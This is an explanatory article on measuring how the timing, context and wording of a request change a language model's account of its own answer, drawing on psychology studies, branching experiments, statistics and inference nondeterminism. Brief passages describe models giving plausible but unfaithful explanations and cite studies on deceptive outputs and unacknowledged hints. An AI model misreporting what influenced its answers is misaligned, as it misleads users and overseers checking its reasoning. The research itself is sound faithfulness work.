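# How the timing, context and wording of a request change a language model's explanation of its own answer

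## Why the way of asking can change the explanation

A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it gave an answer. Users ask for one to check advice or contest a decision, and researchers ask for one to test whether these explanations match what really influenced the answers. The elicitation is the request for the explanation, including its timing, its wording and the conversation around it. Changing the elicitation may change the explanation, even if the answer stays the same.

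Suppose a user gives a model four slogans for a bakery and asks which is best, and the model picks the fourth. The user then asks, "Why did you pick that one?", and the model answers that the fourth slogan is short and easy to remember. If the user had instead asked, "Did its place at the end of the list affect your choice?", the model might have answered that it probably did, a little. If the first message had said that the model would have to justify its pick in terms of the bakery's customers, the model might have written about commuters in a hurry, and might even have picked the second slogan. All three explanations sound sensible, but the user can't tell from their wording which of them, if any, identifies what caused the choice.

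*From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between the plausibility and faithfulness of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Faithfulness is the degree to which it names what really influenced the answer. The paper rates self-explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful. The bakery user, too, has three plausible reasons but no measure of their faithfulness.

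### One token at a time

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its context is all the text it has received or written so far in a run. The model uses this context to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer or explanation of fifty tokens takes fifty such steps.

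Let $x$ be the user's question, $a$ the answer, $r$ the request for an explanation and $e$ the explanation. If the request comes after the answer, the model draws the answer from $P(a \mid x)$ and then the explanation from $P(e \mid x, a, r)$. Because $r$ appears only in the second expression, the request can affect every token of the explanation but not the answer. If the user puts the request in the first message, the expressions become $P(a \mid x, r)$ and $P(e \mid x, r, a)$, so the request can affect the answer as well.

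The explanation also feeds on itself. Its probability is a product of one term per token,

$$P(e \mid x, a, r) = \prod_i P(e_i \mid x, a, r, e_1, \dots, e_{i-1}),$$

so an opening such as "Because it is short" narrows what can sensibly follow. A request that nudges only the first few words can end up changing the whole reason.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard account of how transformers work. Each token position has a long list of numbers, which the model updates layer by layer. Attention modules move information between positions, and other blocks transform each position separately. In models that write text, each position can draw only on itself and the positions before it. So when "Why did you pick that one?" follows the answer, the numbers at the slogans and the answer don't change.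 The request adds new positions, where the model combines information from the earlier text with the words of the request. The model then computes the first word of the explanation from the last of these positions. A question about the end of the list would produce different numbers there, so the two explanations start from different states.

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that writing an explanation is just another run of the model. A true account of the mechanism would have to refer to the training data, parameters or internal activations that produced the answer, and the explanation cannot reflect these if the model has no access to them when writing it. Sarkar proposes calling the result an "exoplanation", because it stands outside what it is meant to explain.

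When a model explains its answer in the same conversation, attention gives it access to numbers it computed while producing that answer, so it may be able to draw on them in its explanation. Experiments are needed to show whether models use this access to report correctly, and Sarkar's paper is a position paper that cites experiments by others. Without experiments, we can say only that a self-explanation is further text generated from a context that includes the request, and that its accuracy is not guaranteed.

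Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the same model can give different outputs and different explanations on identical input, so a difference between two explanations may not come from the request. They also note that models react to changes as small as a missing comma. The bakery user who asks once in each way and gets two different reasons has therefore learned very little, because chance, the punctuation or the meaning of the question could have produced the difference.

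### Describing a decision and reasoning towards it

The same text can help a model reach a decision or describe a decision it has already made. Suppose a model writes a mark out of ten for each slogan and then chooses the one with the highest mark. The marks are already in its context when it chooses, so they can influence the choice. If the model chooses first and writes the marks afterwards, they cannot have influenced the choice, even if they are identical. Researchers call these two orders explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain.

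However, reasoning that comes before an answer does not necessarily influence it. The model may have picked the fourth slogan from the question alone and then written marks to fit. The answer depends on the reasoning only if changing the reasoning would change the answer, which can be tested by swapping the marks for the second and fourth slogans and checking whether the model picks a different one.

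Asking a model for its reasoning can also change that reasoning. In Sarkar's example, a user asks for the capital of France and adds "Explain your answer" in the same message, so the model produces the answer with the request already in its context. Herrewijnen and colleagues treat this as one of their three main reasons for doubt. They argue that a faithful explanation requires keeping the decision separate from the writing of the explanation, and they cite earlier work in which asking for explanations changed the accuracy of the predictions. Such a change in the answer is usually called reactivity.

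An explanation written before the answer may be a real cause of it, but the model might have answered differently without being asked to explain. If the model is asked only afterwards, without warning, the request can't affect the answer, but the explanation can only describe how the model reached it, and that description may be wrong.

### What psychologists found when they asked people

Psychologists found similar problems in people's explanations decades before language models existed. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position had played a part, virtually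 everyone denied it.

In another of their experiments, unlike the one with the stockings, a direct question led more people to acknowledge an influence on their answers than an open question did. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, among them "ocean-moon", and later asked them to name, for instance, a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the answers they were meant to bring to mind (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. When asked an open question about why they had given their answers, students almost never mentioned a word pair, although nearly all of them still remembered nearly all of the pairs. They said things like "My mother uses Tide". When asked specifically about the pairs, about a third said that the pairs had probably had an effect.

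To check whether that third was right, Nisbett and Wilson estimated how many students each pair had really influenced. They subtracted the number who gave the word without having seen the pair from the number who gave it after seeing it, then divided the number who reported an influence by that estimate. Across the eight target words, the ratio ran from 0 to 244%. For some words nobody reported an influence that was there, and for others many more people reported one than the pair can have affected. The direct question led more students to mention the true cause, but the number who mentioned it for a given word did not match the number it had influenced.

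Sometimes the wording of the question makes no difference. Latané and Darley, whose work the same paper reviews, found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. They asked participants about this influence "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly", and the participants always denied it.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions from a general theory of what would plausibly cause what. Their best evidence is perhaps an experiment in which 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* with or without certain descriptions. The descriptions made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who had read a description of a baby's messy crib said that it had increased the impact. Students whose version lacked the descriptions predicted almost exactly the same pattern of effects,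 so people can give such a report without access to the experience it describes.

Nisbett and Wilson concede that the hidden influence was often only one of several causes, so people may have been right to name another as more important. They also concede that shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would look silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and concludes that their data do not hold up when analyzed for demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment from which participants can work out which answer the experimenter expects. The four-to-one ratio also describes only the group. Some of the people who chose the rightmost pair would have chosen it anyway, so for them it was true that position had nothing to do with it, but even a better interview could not identify them.

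Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, tried to predict when people's reports on their own thinking would be good and when asking for them would disrupt the task. They assume that people can report what they are attending to now and whatever they attended to earlier that reached long-term memory. People who think aloud only voice what they are already attending to, so thinking aloud should at most slow the task down. People who have to give reasons must often find information they didn't need for the task, which should change how they do it.

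The studies they collected mostly fit. In one, 40 people thought aloud while learning to tell pairs of letters apart, and 20 worked in silence. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but the people who talked took about 50% longer. In another, people practised the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. Those who had to state a reason for every move found shorter solutions during practice and did much better afterwards on a harder version with six disks. In a follow-up, people who gave their reasons silently also needed fewer moves, so the benefit did not come from talking itself.

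Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, later tested the distinction on a much larger scale. Their meta-analysis covered 94 comparisons of people who spoke during a task with people who did the same task silently, with almost 3,500 participants in all. Thinking aloud had an average effect on performance indistinguishable from zero (r = –.03), while instructions to describe or explain one's thoughts improved performance. All the procedures tended to make people slower. Some experiments have found that thinking aloud altered accuracy in simple addition and in choices between two gambles. Still, the main result is strong evidence that "say what you are thinking" and "explain what you are doing" are different treatments, even though both sound like harmless requests for a report.

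Ericsson and Simon also compared three ways of finding out whether someone had worked towards an intermediate goal, X. The experimenter can ask "Did you use X as a subgoal?" and get a yes. The experimenter can ask whether the person used any subgoals, and which, and be told X. Or the person can mention X unprompted while giving a general account. All three answers appear to give the same information, but Ericsson and Simon rate the unprompted mention as the strongest evidence and the bare yes as the weakest, because anyone can say yes without remembering anything. However, an experimenter who waits for an unprompted mention will miss influences that people could have confirmed if asked, as happened with the word pairs.

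Timing also matters. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) compared reports that people gave while making a decision with reports they gave afterwards. The reports given during the decision contained more separate statements and more information about the steps leading to it. The added detail isn't necessarily accurate, but readers can't check a step that a report leaves out.

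In 2005 Johansson, Hall and colleagues ran an experiment on what they called choice blindness. They asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and then asked them why they had chosen the face they were now holding. Many people did not notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the procedure in 2013, and for some of the choices they added a guided interview that led people back through the moment of choosing. People noticed the swap more often when they had this interview. So failing to notice the swap under one way of asking does not show that the information was gone. The interview may have helped people recover something they would otherwise have passed over, or the extra time spent on the choice may have fixed it more firmly in memory.

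### Nobody can ask a person twice from the same state

The obvious way to settle such questions, though impossible with people, would be to ask one shopper the open question at the moment of choosing the stockings, then return everything to that moment and ask about position instead.

When people are asked about an earlier state of mind, what has happened since can change their answer. According to Ericsson and Simon, counting backwards by sevens for a few seconds is enough to make a person forget what they were just holding in mind. People can also misremember their past opinions as closer to their present ones. Nisbett and Wilson describe a study in which high-school students gave their views on busing children to integrate schools, and a week or two later took part in a discussion where a planted student argued hard against their views. Most of those who had been in favour of busing ended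 up against it. The experimenters then asked the students to recall their original views, and reminded them that the original forms were on file. The students who had been in favour recalled having been, on average, against.

Practice also makes it harder for people to explain how they do a task. As they repeat it, the steps become automatic and they stop paying attention to them, so an expert may be unable to report what a beginner could easily describe. When someone repeats a task so that they can be asked a different question about it, the earlier attempt has already changed them slightly.

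The first question can also affect later answers. Ericsson and Simon warn that asking for a certain kind of information can hint at which parts of the task are important, and that people may change how they work to have that information ready next time. For example, a shopper who has been asked "Did the position matter?" already has that hint when later asked "Why this pair?"

Psychologists work around this by asking different groups different questions. Comparing the groups can show how much a question changes reports on average, but not what this shopper would have said about this choice if the interviewer had used other words.

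An experimenter can return a language model to the state it was in just after it answered. With fixed software and settings, that state depends only on the model's parameters and the text so far. The experimenter can therefore save the text at the end of the answer and continue from it several times, with a different request each time. This is called branching, and no continuation contains any trace of the others.

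An experimenter can vary the timing, context and wording of the request for an explanation. The request can come before or after the answer, and if it comes after, the experimenter may or may not have told the model in advance that it would have to explain itself. The request can appear in the original conversation or in a fresh context, which contains nothing from that conversation except what the experimenter copies in. The wording can range from a plain "why?" to a specific question about one suspected cause, with or without instructions on the form of the reply.

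The timing, context and wording of a request are hard to change separately. Asking for an explanation before the answer also changes the context in which the model answers. It usually changes the wording too, because "Why did you pick that one?" makes no sense until the model has picked something. The bakery user who asked at the outset for a justification in terms of customers changed both the timing and the wording. If the model then writes about commuters, either the early timing or the word "customers" may be responsible.

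## Rerunning a model to isolate the effect of the request

To find out what put commuters into the explanation, an experimenter has to change either the timing of the request or its wording and leave the other alone. This is easiest when the request comes after the answer. Suppose the experimenter suspects that the model will mention the fourth slogan's place in the list more often if the request invites a comparison. The procedure is:

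1. Ask the question, let the model answer, and save the transcript up to the end of the answer, along with the model version and the settings.
2. Write two requests that differ in one element, such as "Why did you pick that one?" and "Why did you pick that one over the other three?"
3. Send the saved transcript followed by the first request, then the saved transcript followed by the second, and keep alternating until there are, say, 100 explanations of each kind.
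4. Mark which reasons each explanation gives, without knowing which request produced it.
5. Compare how often each reason appears under the two requests.

Each version of the request is an arm of the experiment, and the text that the arms share word for word is their prefix. Here the prefix is the whole conversation up to the request. Both arms use the same model and contain the same slogans in the same order, including the same randomly sampled fourth slogan. They differ only in the request and in the random sampling of the explanation. If the explanations differ by more than chance would produce, the request caused the difference.

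The comparison can't show which explanations are true. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a game in which a user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks for the number. If the software always takes the most probable token until that question and draws at random afterwards, different runs can produce different numbers, even though all were in the same state when the question arrived. So the model can't already have chosen a different number in each run. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating the later report as evidence that the choice, or the reason for it, already existed.

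If the model cites brevity in some branches and position in others, the explanations can't reflect different histories, because all the branches share the same one. Brevity and position may both have influenced the answer, or neither may have.

### Telling a difference from chance

Let $h$ be the prefix, $r_1$ and $r_2$ the two requests, and $R$ the main reason in the explanation. The effect of changing the request is the distance between two probability distributions:

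$$D\big(P(R \mid h, r_1),\ P(R \mid h, r_2)\big).$$

A simple choice for $D$ is the total variation distance. It takes the difference in probability for each possible reason $k$, ignores the signs, adds the differences up and halves the sum:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \big|P(R=k \mid h, r_1) - P(R=k \mid h, r_2)\big|.$$

$D$ is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no reason in common. If the experimenter records only whether an explanation mentions position, $D$ is the difference between the two mention rates.

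The experimenter has to estimate these probabilities from samples, which makes the distance look larger than it is. Suppose the model gives each of five main reasons 20% of the time. Two batches of 100 explanations from the same arm will then be about 0.11 apart on average, although the true distance is zero. A distance of 0.11 between two different arms would therefore not be evidence that the arms differ.

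The experimenter should first compare two batches from the same arm. The distance between them shows the noise level, which the distance between the arms has to exceed. A single comparison also depends on luck, so the experimenter can add a second check by pooling the explanations from both arms, splitting them at random into two groups, measuring the distance between the groups, and repeating this a thousand times. If the request makes no difference, the distance between the arms should be typical of the distances between the shuffled groups. Shuffling reproduces only the noise within the data already collected, while a second batch from another day also picks up changes in the server or in how strictly someone marks the reasons.

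Now suppose the explanations mention position in 20 of 100 runs under the first request and in 35 of 100 under the second. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{100} + \frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{100}} \approx 0.12.$$

The true difference could plausibly be from 3 to 27 points, so the experimenter can be fairly confident that the request matters but has little idea how much. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it to 6 points would take 400 explanations per arm, and reducing it to 5 would take about 600.

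The margin is also valid only if the experimenter decided beforehand to look at position. Someone who compares the arms on twenty different reasons should expect about one to cross the 95% threshold by chance.

### A hundred runs of one transcript

The 15 points apply only to one answer to one question, and more runs from the same transcript wouldn't show how the model responds to these two requests in general. With other slogans, or with the same slogans and a different pick, inviting a comparison might have no effect or might make the model mention position less.

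Suppose the experimenter uses $T$ transcripts and collects $n$ explanations per arm from each. The variance of the estimated average effect is roughly

$$\frac{\tau^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2}{nT},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effect from one transcript to another, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise from drawing one explanation in each arm (about 0.39 in the example). Increasing $n$ shrinks only the second term.

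If $\tau$ is 20 points, one transcript with 100 explanations per arm estimates the average effect with a margin of about 41 points. Using 100 transcripts with one explanation per arm takes the same total number of explanations and reduces the margin to about 13 points. An experimenter with only one transcript would calculate a margin of 12 points rather than 41, because one transcript can't show how much the effect varies across transcripts.

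Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of related questions, on subjects such as heart disease and income. Each model produced one output per question, with either the answer or the explanation first, at random. This design suits their purpose of measuring how much explanations help an observer predict a model's answers across questions. But with one output per question, nobody can tell whether a particular explanation would have changed if the order had been reversed, or if the model had been run again in the same order.

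To learn about both the average and the individual cases, an experimenter needs many transcripts and several explanations per arm from each. The margin of error should be calculated from the variation between transcripts, because explanations of the same answer tend to resemble each other. Treating 100 transcripts with ten explanations each as 1,000 independent observations makes the margin too small.

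### What two arms can share

Only some comparisons allow the arms to share everything up to the request.

| Comparison | What the arms share | What changes besides the element under test |
|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of an unannounced request | The question and the answer, word for word | Nothing before the request |
| Same conversation or fresh context | The content of the question and answer | Their position, who appears to have said them, and any text that introduces them |
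| Announced or unannounced request | The original question | Possibly the answer |
| Request before or after the answer | The original question | Possibly the answer, and usually the wording |

A request is unannounced if it first appears after the model has answered. In a long conversation, usually only the first request is unannounced. Once the user has asked "Why did you pick that one?" about the slogans, the model writes its next answer with that request in its context, which can affect the answer. A developer's instructions at the start of a conversation can also announce a request, for example by telling the model to be ready to justify its advice. The experimenter therefore needs to check both the developer's instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation.

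To create a fresh context, the experimenter might copy the question and the answer into a message that begins "A model was asked to choose between these slogans and chose the fourth." The facts are the same, but the answer is now in the user's message instead of the model's own turn. If the explanations change, the cause could be the missing conversation, the change of speaker or the introductory sentence. Sending the old transcript back turn by turn doesn't create a fresh context, and for a model without hidden reasoning it only creates another branch of the original conversation.

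An announced request can change the explanation in two ways. It can change the answer that the model has to explain, and it can change how the model explains a given answer. With $m$ for the announcement, the probability of a reason is

$$P(R \mid x, m, r) = \sum_a P(a \mid x, m)\,P(R \mid x, m, a, r),$$

and the announcement appears in both factors. Suppose that without an announcement the model picks the fourth slogan in 80% of runs and the second in 20%. It cites brevity in half of its explanations for the fourth slogan and in a tenth of those for the second, so brevity appears in 42% of all explanations. Now suppose that the announcement changes the picks to 40% and 60%, and that the model explains each slogan exactly as before. Brevity falls to 26%. An experimenter who looked only at the explanations would find a drop of 16 points and might conclude that announcing the request makes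 the model less inclined to cite brevity, when in fact it makes the model pick the shorter slogan less often.

Runs that give the fourth slogan with an announcement may not be comparable to runs that give it without one, so comparing only runs with the same answer may not isolate the announcement's effect. The experimenter should at least report how often each answer occurs with and without the announcement. In runs with the announcement, the experimenter can still compare wordings of the request by branching after the answer.

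### Why replays differ even at temperature 0

Most differences between two runs from the same transcript come from sampling, the random draw of each token. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same text always produces the same continuation.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab reported sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open-weight Qwen model with 235 billion parameters at temperature 0 and getting 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

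The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 gets lost, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Other users' traffic can therefore change the last digits of a token's probability. That is enough to change which token the model picks when two are almost tied, and everything after that token can then change too.

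The length of an output strongly affects whether a rerun will reproduce it. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) had 24 models answer 500 multiple-choice questions twice, with the options in four different orders each time, always taking the most probable token. Only 6 of the 48,000 choices differed between the two rounds. A hundred-word explanation has many more points than a single-letter answer at which two tokens are almost equally probable and a rerun could pick the other one.

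Rounding also affects the saved prefix. The model wrote its answer one token at a time, but when the experimenter sends the transcript back, the server may process all of it at once. Thinking Machines Lab points out that this can also change the order of the additions. The numbers in the restored state may therefore differ in their last digits from those in the model's state when it finished answering.

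When the lab replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the change increased the time needed to generate 1,000 responses from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan et al. (2025) propose storing the model's parameters at 16-bit precision but doing the calculations at 32-bit to reduce rounding errors.

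Most tests of elicitation don't need exact replay, because the experimenter is comparing two distributions and rounding adds only a little noise to both. Using temperature 0 to avoid sampling many explanations is a bigger problem, even on a perfectly repeatable server. Suppose an explanation can open in two ways, one citing brevity and one citing position. If a new request lowers the probability of the brevity opening from 51% to 49%, the explanation at temperature 0 switches from brevity to position. If the request lowers it from 90% to 55%, the explanation at temperature 0 still cites brevity, so the experimenter sees no change.

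Updates to a hosted model are a bigger problem because they can affect only one arm. The company that runs the model may change it, or the software or hardware behind it, without telling users. Thinking Machines Lab notes that even an otherwise repeatable calculation can give a different value on another type of processor or version of the software. If an experimenter collects one arm on Monday and the other on Thursday, and an update happens on Wednesday, the experimenter can't tell whether the update or the request caused a difference between them. Alternating between the arms, as in step 3 above, spreads the effect of an update over both. Collecting another batch from the first arm at the end helps to detect it. Experimenters who run an open-weight model on their own machine can keep the same version for as long as they like.

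### Reasoning that the next turn leaves out

Many current models write reasoning $g$, often hidden from the user, before they give the visible answer. The model then draws its answer from $P(a \mid x, g)$. If the interface removes $g$ before the user asks why, the model draws its explanation from $P(e \mid x, a, r)$ and has to explain the answer without the reasoning it used to reach it. For example, the hidden reasoning about the slogans might have included a remark that the last one stands out because it comes last. When the user asks "Why did you pick that one?", the model may no longer be able to read that remark.

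As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide described this practice, in which the interface carries the visible input and output over to the next turn and discards the reasoning. Users can't easily put the reasoning back, since OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* states that they see it only in summarized form. In a forum post, *Responses API Context Management*, a developer quotes another passage from OpenAI's documentation, which says the model isn't shown older reasoning even if developers send it. The main exception is for function calls, in which the model has a program do something and waits for the result. In that case, the reasoning stays until the model has finished its answer.

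With an open-weight model, the experimenter controls the text, but the recommended format may also leave out the model's earlier reasoning. For its gpt-oss models, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to drop this reasoning once the model has given a final answer. An experimenter can keep it in, but would then be testing the model in a format that its developer doesn't recommend.

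Whether Anthropic's interface keeps reasoning from earlier turns depends on the model. Anthropic's *Context windows*, as of June 2026, describes an interface that removes it. For newer models, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that developers send the encrypted reasoning back with each new message, and the interface checks that nothing before that reasoning has changed. An experimenter can therefore try different requests after the answer with the reasoning still in place. If an earlier message, the developer's instructions or the list of available tools has changed, the interface rejects the request, unless the developer has chosen to drop the affected reasoning and continue without it.

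If a researcher inserts an announcement into the first message of a saved transcript and the interface drops the reasoning, the edited arm differs from the original in both the announcement and the missing reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* support article, the rule applies to all accounts for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but for several other models only to accounts created since August 31, 2026. The same script can therefore run normally for one researcher and fail for another. On some models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked one, can use it. If another laboratory repeats the experiment on those models from a shared transcript, the interface drops the reasoning and returns an explanation without an error message.

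The rules allow developers to remove all the reasoning from the start of the conversation up to a chosen point. An experimenter can therefore continue from the same visible transcript with and without that reasoning, ask the same question each time, and measure how much the explanation depends on the reasoning.

If the reasoning is missing from both runs, a comparison of two wordings is still fair, though it applies to a model without that reasoning in its context. A comparison of timing is unfair, because the reasoning is still in context when the model explains itself in the same turn as its answer, but may be gone by the next turn. The difference between the two explanations then combines the effect of timing with the effect of losing the reasoning.

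### What a shared random seed does

Many programs let the user fix the random seed, a number that determines the sequence of random numbers used for sampling. Running both requests with the same seed may not isolate the effect of the request on the explanation.

How well this works depends on how the software draws a token. One common method is the Gumbel-max method. For each token $t$ in the vocabulary, the software adds a random number $u_t$ to the logarithm of the token's probability, and it picks the token with the highest total:

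$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_t\,(\log p_t + u_t).$$

Two runs with the same seed have the same $u_t$ at the first step. If the requests lead to similar probabilities, the runs will probably start with the same word. But once one explanation contains an extra word, matching words no longer fall at the same step, so the random numbers that help choose "short" in one explanation help choose an unrelated word in the other.

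People who simulate epidemics have the same problem. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes two simulations of a population, one with a vaccine and one without, that use the same seed. When someone becomes infected in only one simulation, later events such as recoveries and further infections receive different random numbers in the two simulations. The programmer can in principle tie each random number to a particular event, such as one person's recovery. Doing the same for two explanations is hard because there is no general way to match the words in one to the words in the other.

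In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) developed a more careful form of pairing. Their program saves the state of the random number generator at every position in a text, so they can change a word and regenerate the rest with the original random numbers at each position. They note that restarting with the same seed would not do this, because the new run starts partway through the text and would use the first random numbers there.

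In one example, a model wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds treasure and loses everything. The researchers changed her name to Maeve and regenerated the rest with the same random numbers. The next sentences stayed almost the same, but later Maeve was reunited with a lost love. With new random numbers, the story diverged after only a few words. Across 4,000 edited outputs from each of two models, reusing the random numbers kept the text closer to the original on average. Even so, changing one name led to a different ending, so changing the request can be expected to affect the output at least as much.

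Pairing can still reduce the number of samples an experimenter needs. Let $X$ and $Y$ be 1 if the explanation in the first and second arm mentions position, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y - X) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y).$$

If two explanations generated with the same random numbers tend to either both mention position or both omit it, the covariance is positive and the difference becomes less noisy. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin in the earlier example would fall from 12 points to about 9. Pairing doesn't change the average mention rate in each arm, because it affects only which explanations are matched.

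Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, measured how much pairing reduces the number of samples needed to compare different models on the same prompts. Comparing two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters took 40% fewer samples on computer science questions, and comparing very similar models took up to 75% fewer. For very different models, there was essentially no reduction. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) likewise reports that in simulated economies, pairing does no better than independent runs when the outcomes under a shared seed are only weakly correlated. Two slightly different requests might behave like two similar models, but explanations run to many tokens and soon diverge. An experimenter should measure the correlation in a pilot run before relying on it.

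Pairing also changes the meaning of some results. Suppose an explanation is a single token, "position" or "length", and "position" has a probability of 20% under the first request and 35% under the second. If the runs are independent, the two explanations in a pair will differ 41% of the time. If the runs share random numbers, a proof by Corvelo Benz and colleagues implies that the explanations will differ only 15% of the time. The model and the requests are the same in both cases, so a report that "41% of explanations changed" would mostly describe the sampling. The difference in mention rates is a better measure because it is 15 points either way.

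Reusing the random numbers seems to reveal the explanation that this particular run would have produced under the other request, which ordinary branching can't do. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to texts whose random numbers nobody saved, by inferring numbers that could have produced them. But Chatzi and colleagues point out that two sampling methods can match on every token's probability and still give different results for what would have happened in a single run, so the answer depends partly on the sampling software. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) adds that reusing the numbers always raises the probability of the token that appeared originally. The second explanation in a pair will therefore tend to repeat the words of the first, which can hide some of the effect of the new request.

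Experimenters who share a seed should share it only between the two arms of one pair. Ali had a model answer a set of multiple-choice questions repeatedly, with one seed for the whole set and a new seed for each repetition. Each answer, taken alone, still had the right probabilities, but the proportions of A, B, C and D varied between repetitions almost 12 times as much as they would have if the answers had been independent. This happened because the same random numbers favoured the same letter in many questions. When every answer had its own seed, the variation was almost exactly the amount expected by chance. In a test of explanations, using a single seed for all transcripts could favour the same opening words in all of them, and a hundred transcripts would then provide much less evidence than the margin of error suggests.

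## Scoring the reasons a model reports

The experimenter must decide which reasons each explanation gives before comparing explanations from two arms. Checking whether those reasons are true also requires separate evidence of what influenced the answers.

### From free text to a list of reasons

The easiest method is a keyword match. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) inserted single words into questions and counted a word as a reported reason if the explanation contained it or another word with the same stem. Anyone can repeat this count exactly, but it misses synonyms and counts a word as a reason even when the explanation calls it irrelevant.

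Denials are a serious problem in tests of elicitation because some requests lead to more of them than others. If the bakery user asks "Did its place at the end of the list affect your choice?", the model may reply "No, its place made no difference", and a search for "place" will count that as a mention. A plain "Why?" rarely leads to such denials. Keyword matching could therefore show a large difference between the arms even if the model gave position as a reason equally often in both.

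A judge model, a language model asked to classify the text, can recognise synonyms and denials. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of whether models acknowledge planted hints in their reasoning, the researchers first searched for phrases such as "the professor said", using search patterns they had tested on runs without a hint. If the search found nothing, three judge models voted on whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

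The scoring method can change the result considerably. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The share of cases scored as acknowledging the hint was 74.4% with a keyword search and 82.6% with a keyword search supplemented by judge models. It was 69.7% with a separate, stricter judge, which required that the reasoning relied on the hint. For one model, the two methods that used judges differed by 30.6 points. For two others, the stricter judge gave the higher figure, so a fixed correction wouldn't make the methods agree.

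Human coders also make mistakes, so two of them should mark the same sample independently. Their raw agreement can be misleading. If each marks position in 10% of explanations, they will agree on 82% by chance, mostly because both leave position unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Here, 91% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.5. An experimenter who uses a judge model should compare its marks with those of human coders on a sample from each arm, because errors that differ between the arms do the most harm.

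Suppose a coder correctly marks a share $s$ of the true mentions and wrongly marks a share $f$ of the other explanations. If $s$ and $f$ are the same in both arms and the true mention rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the recorded difference is $(s-f)(p_2-p_1)$. With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, a true difference of 15 points shrinks to about 13. If $s$ or $f$ differs between the arms, the coder can record a difference where none exists.

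### What really influenced the answer

The experimenter can test whether position influenced the choice of slogan by moving the slogan and running the model again. Suppose the model picks the slogan in 60 of 100 runs when the slogan is fourth and in 40 of 100 when it is second, with everything else as similar as possible. Moving the slogan from second to fourth then raised its chance of being picked by about 20 percentage points. If the model read a request for an explanation before answering in the original run, the reruns must include that request too, since it may have changed how much position matters.

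As with the shoppers and the stockings, this doesn't show which of the 60 choices depended on position. At least 20 of them must have, because the move lowered the total by that many, but others may have too. An experimenter who samples answers at random should therefore measure influence over many runs of a question instead of labelling individual runs.

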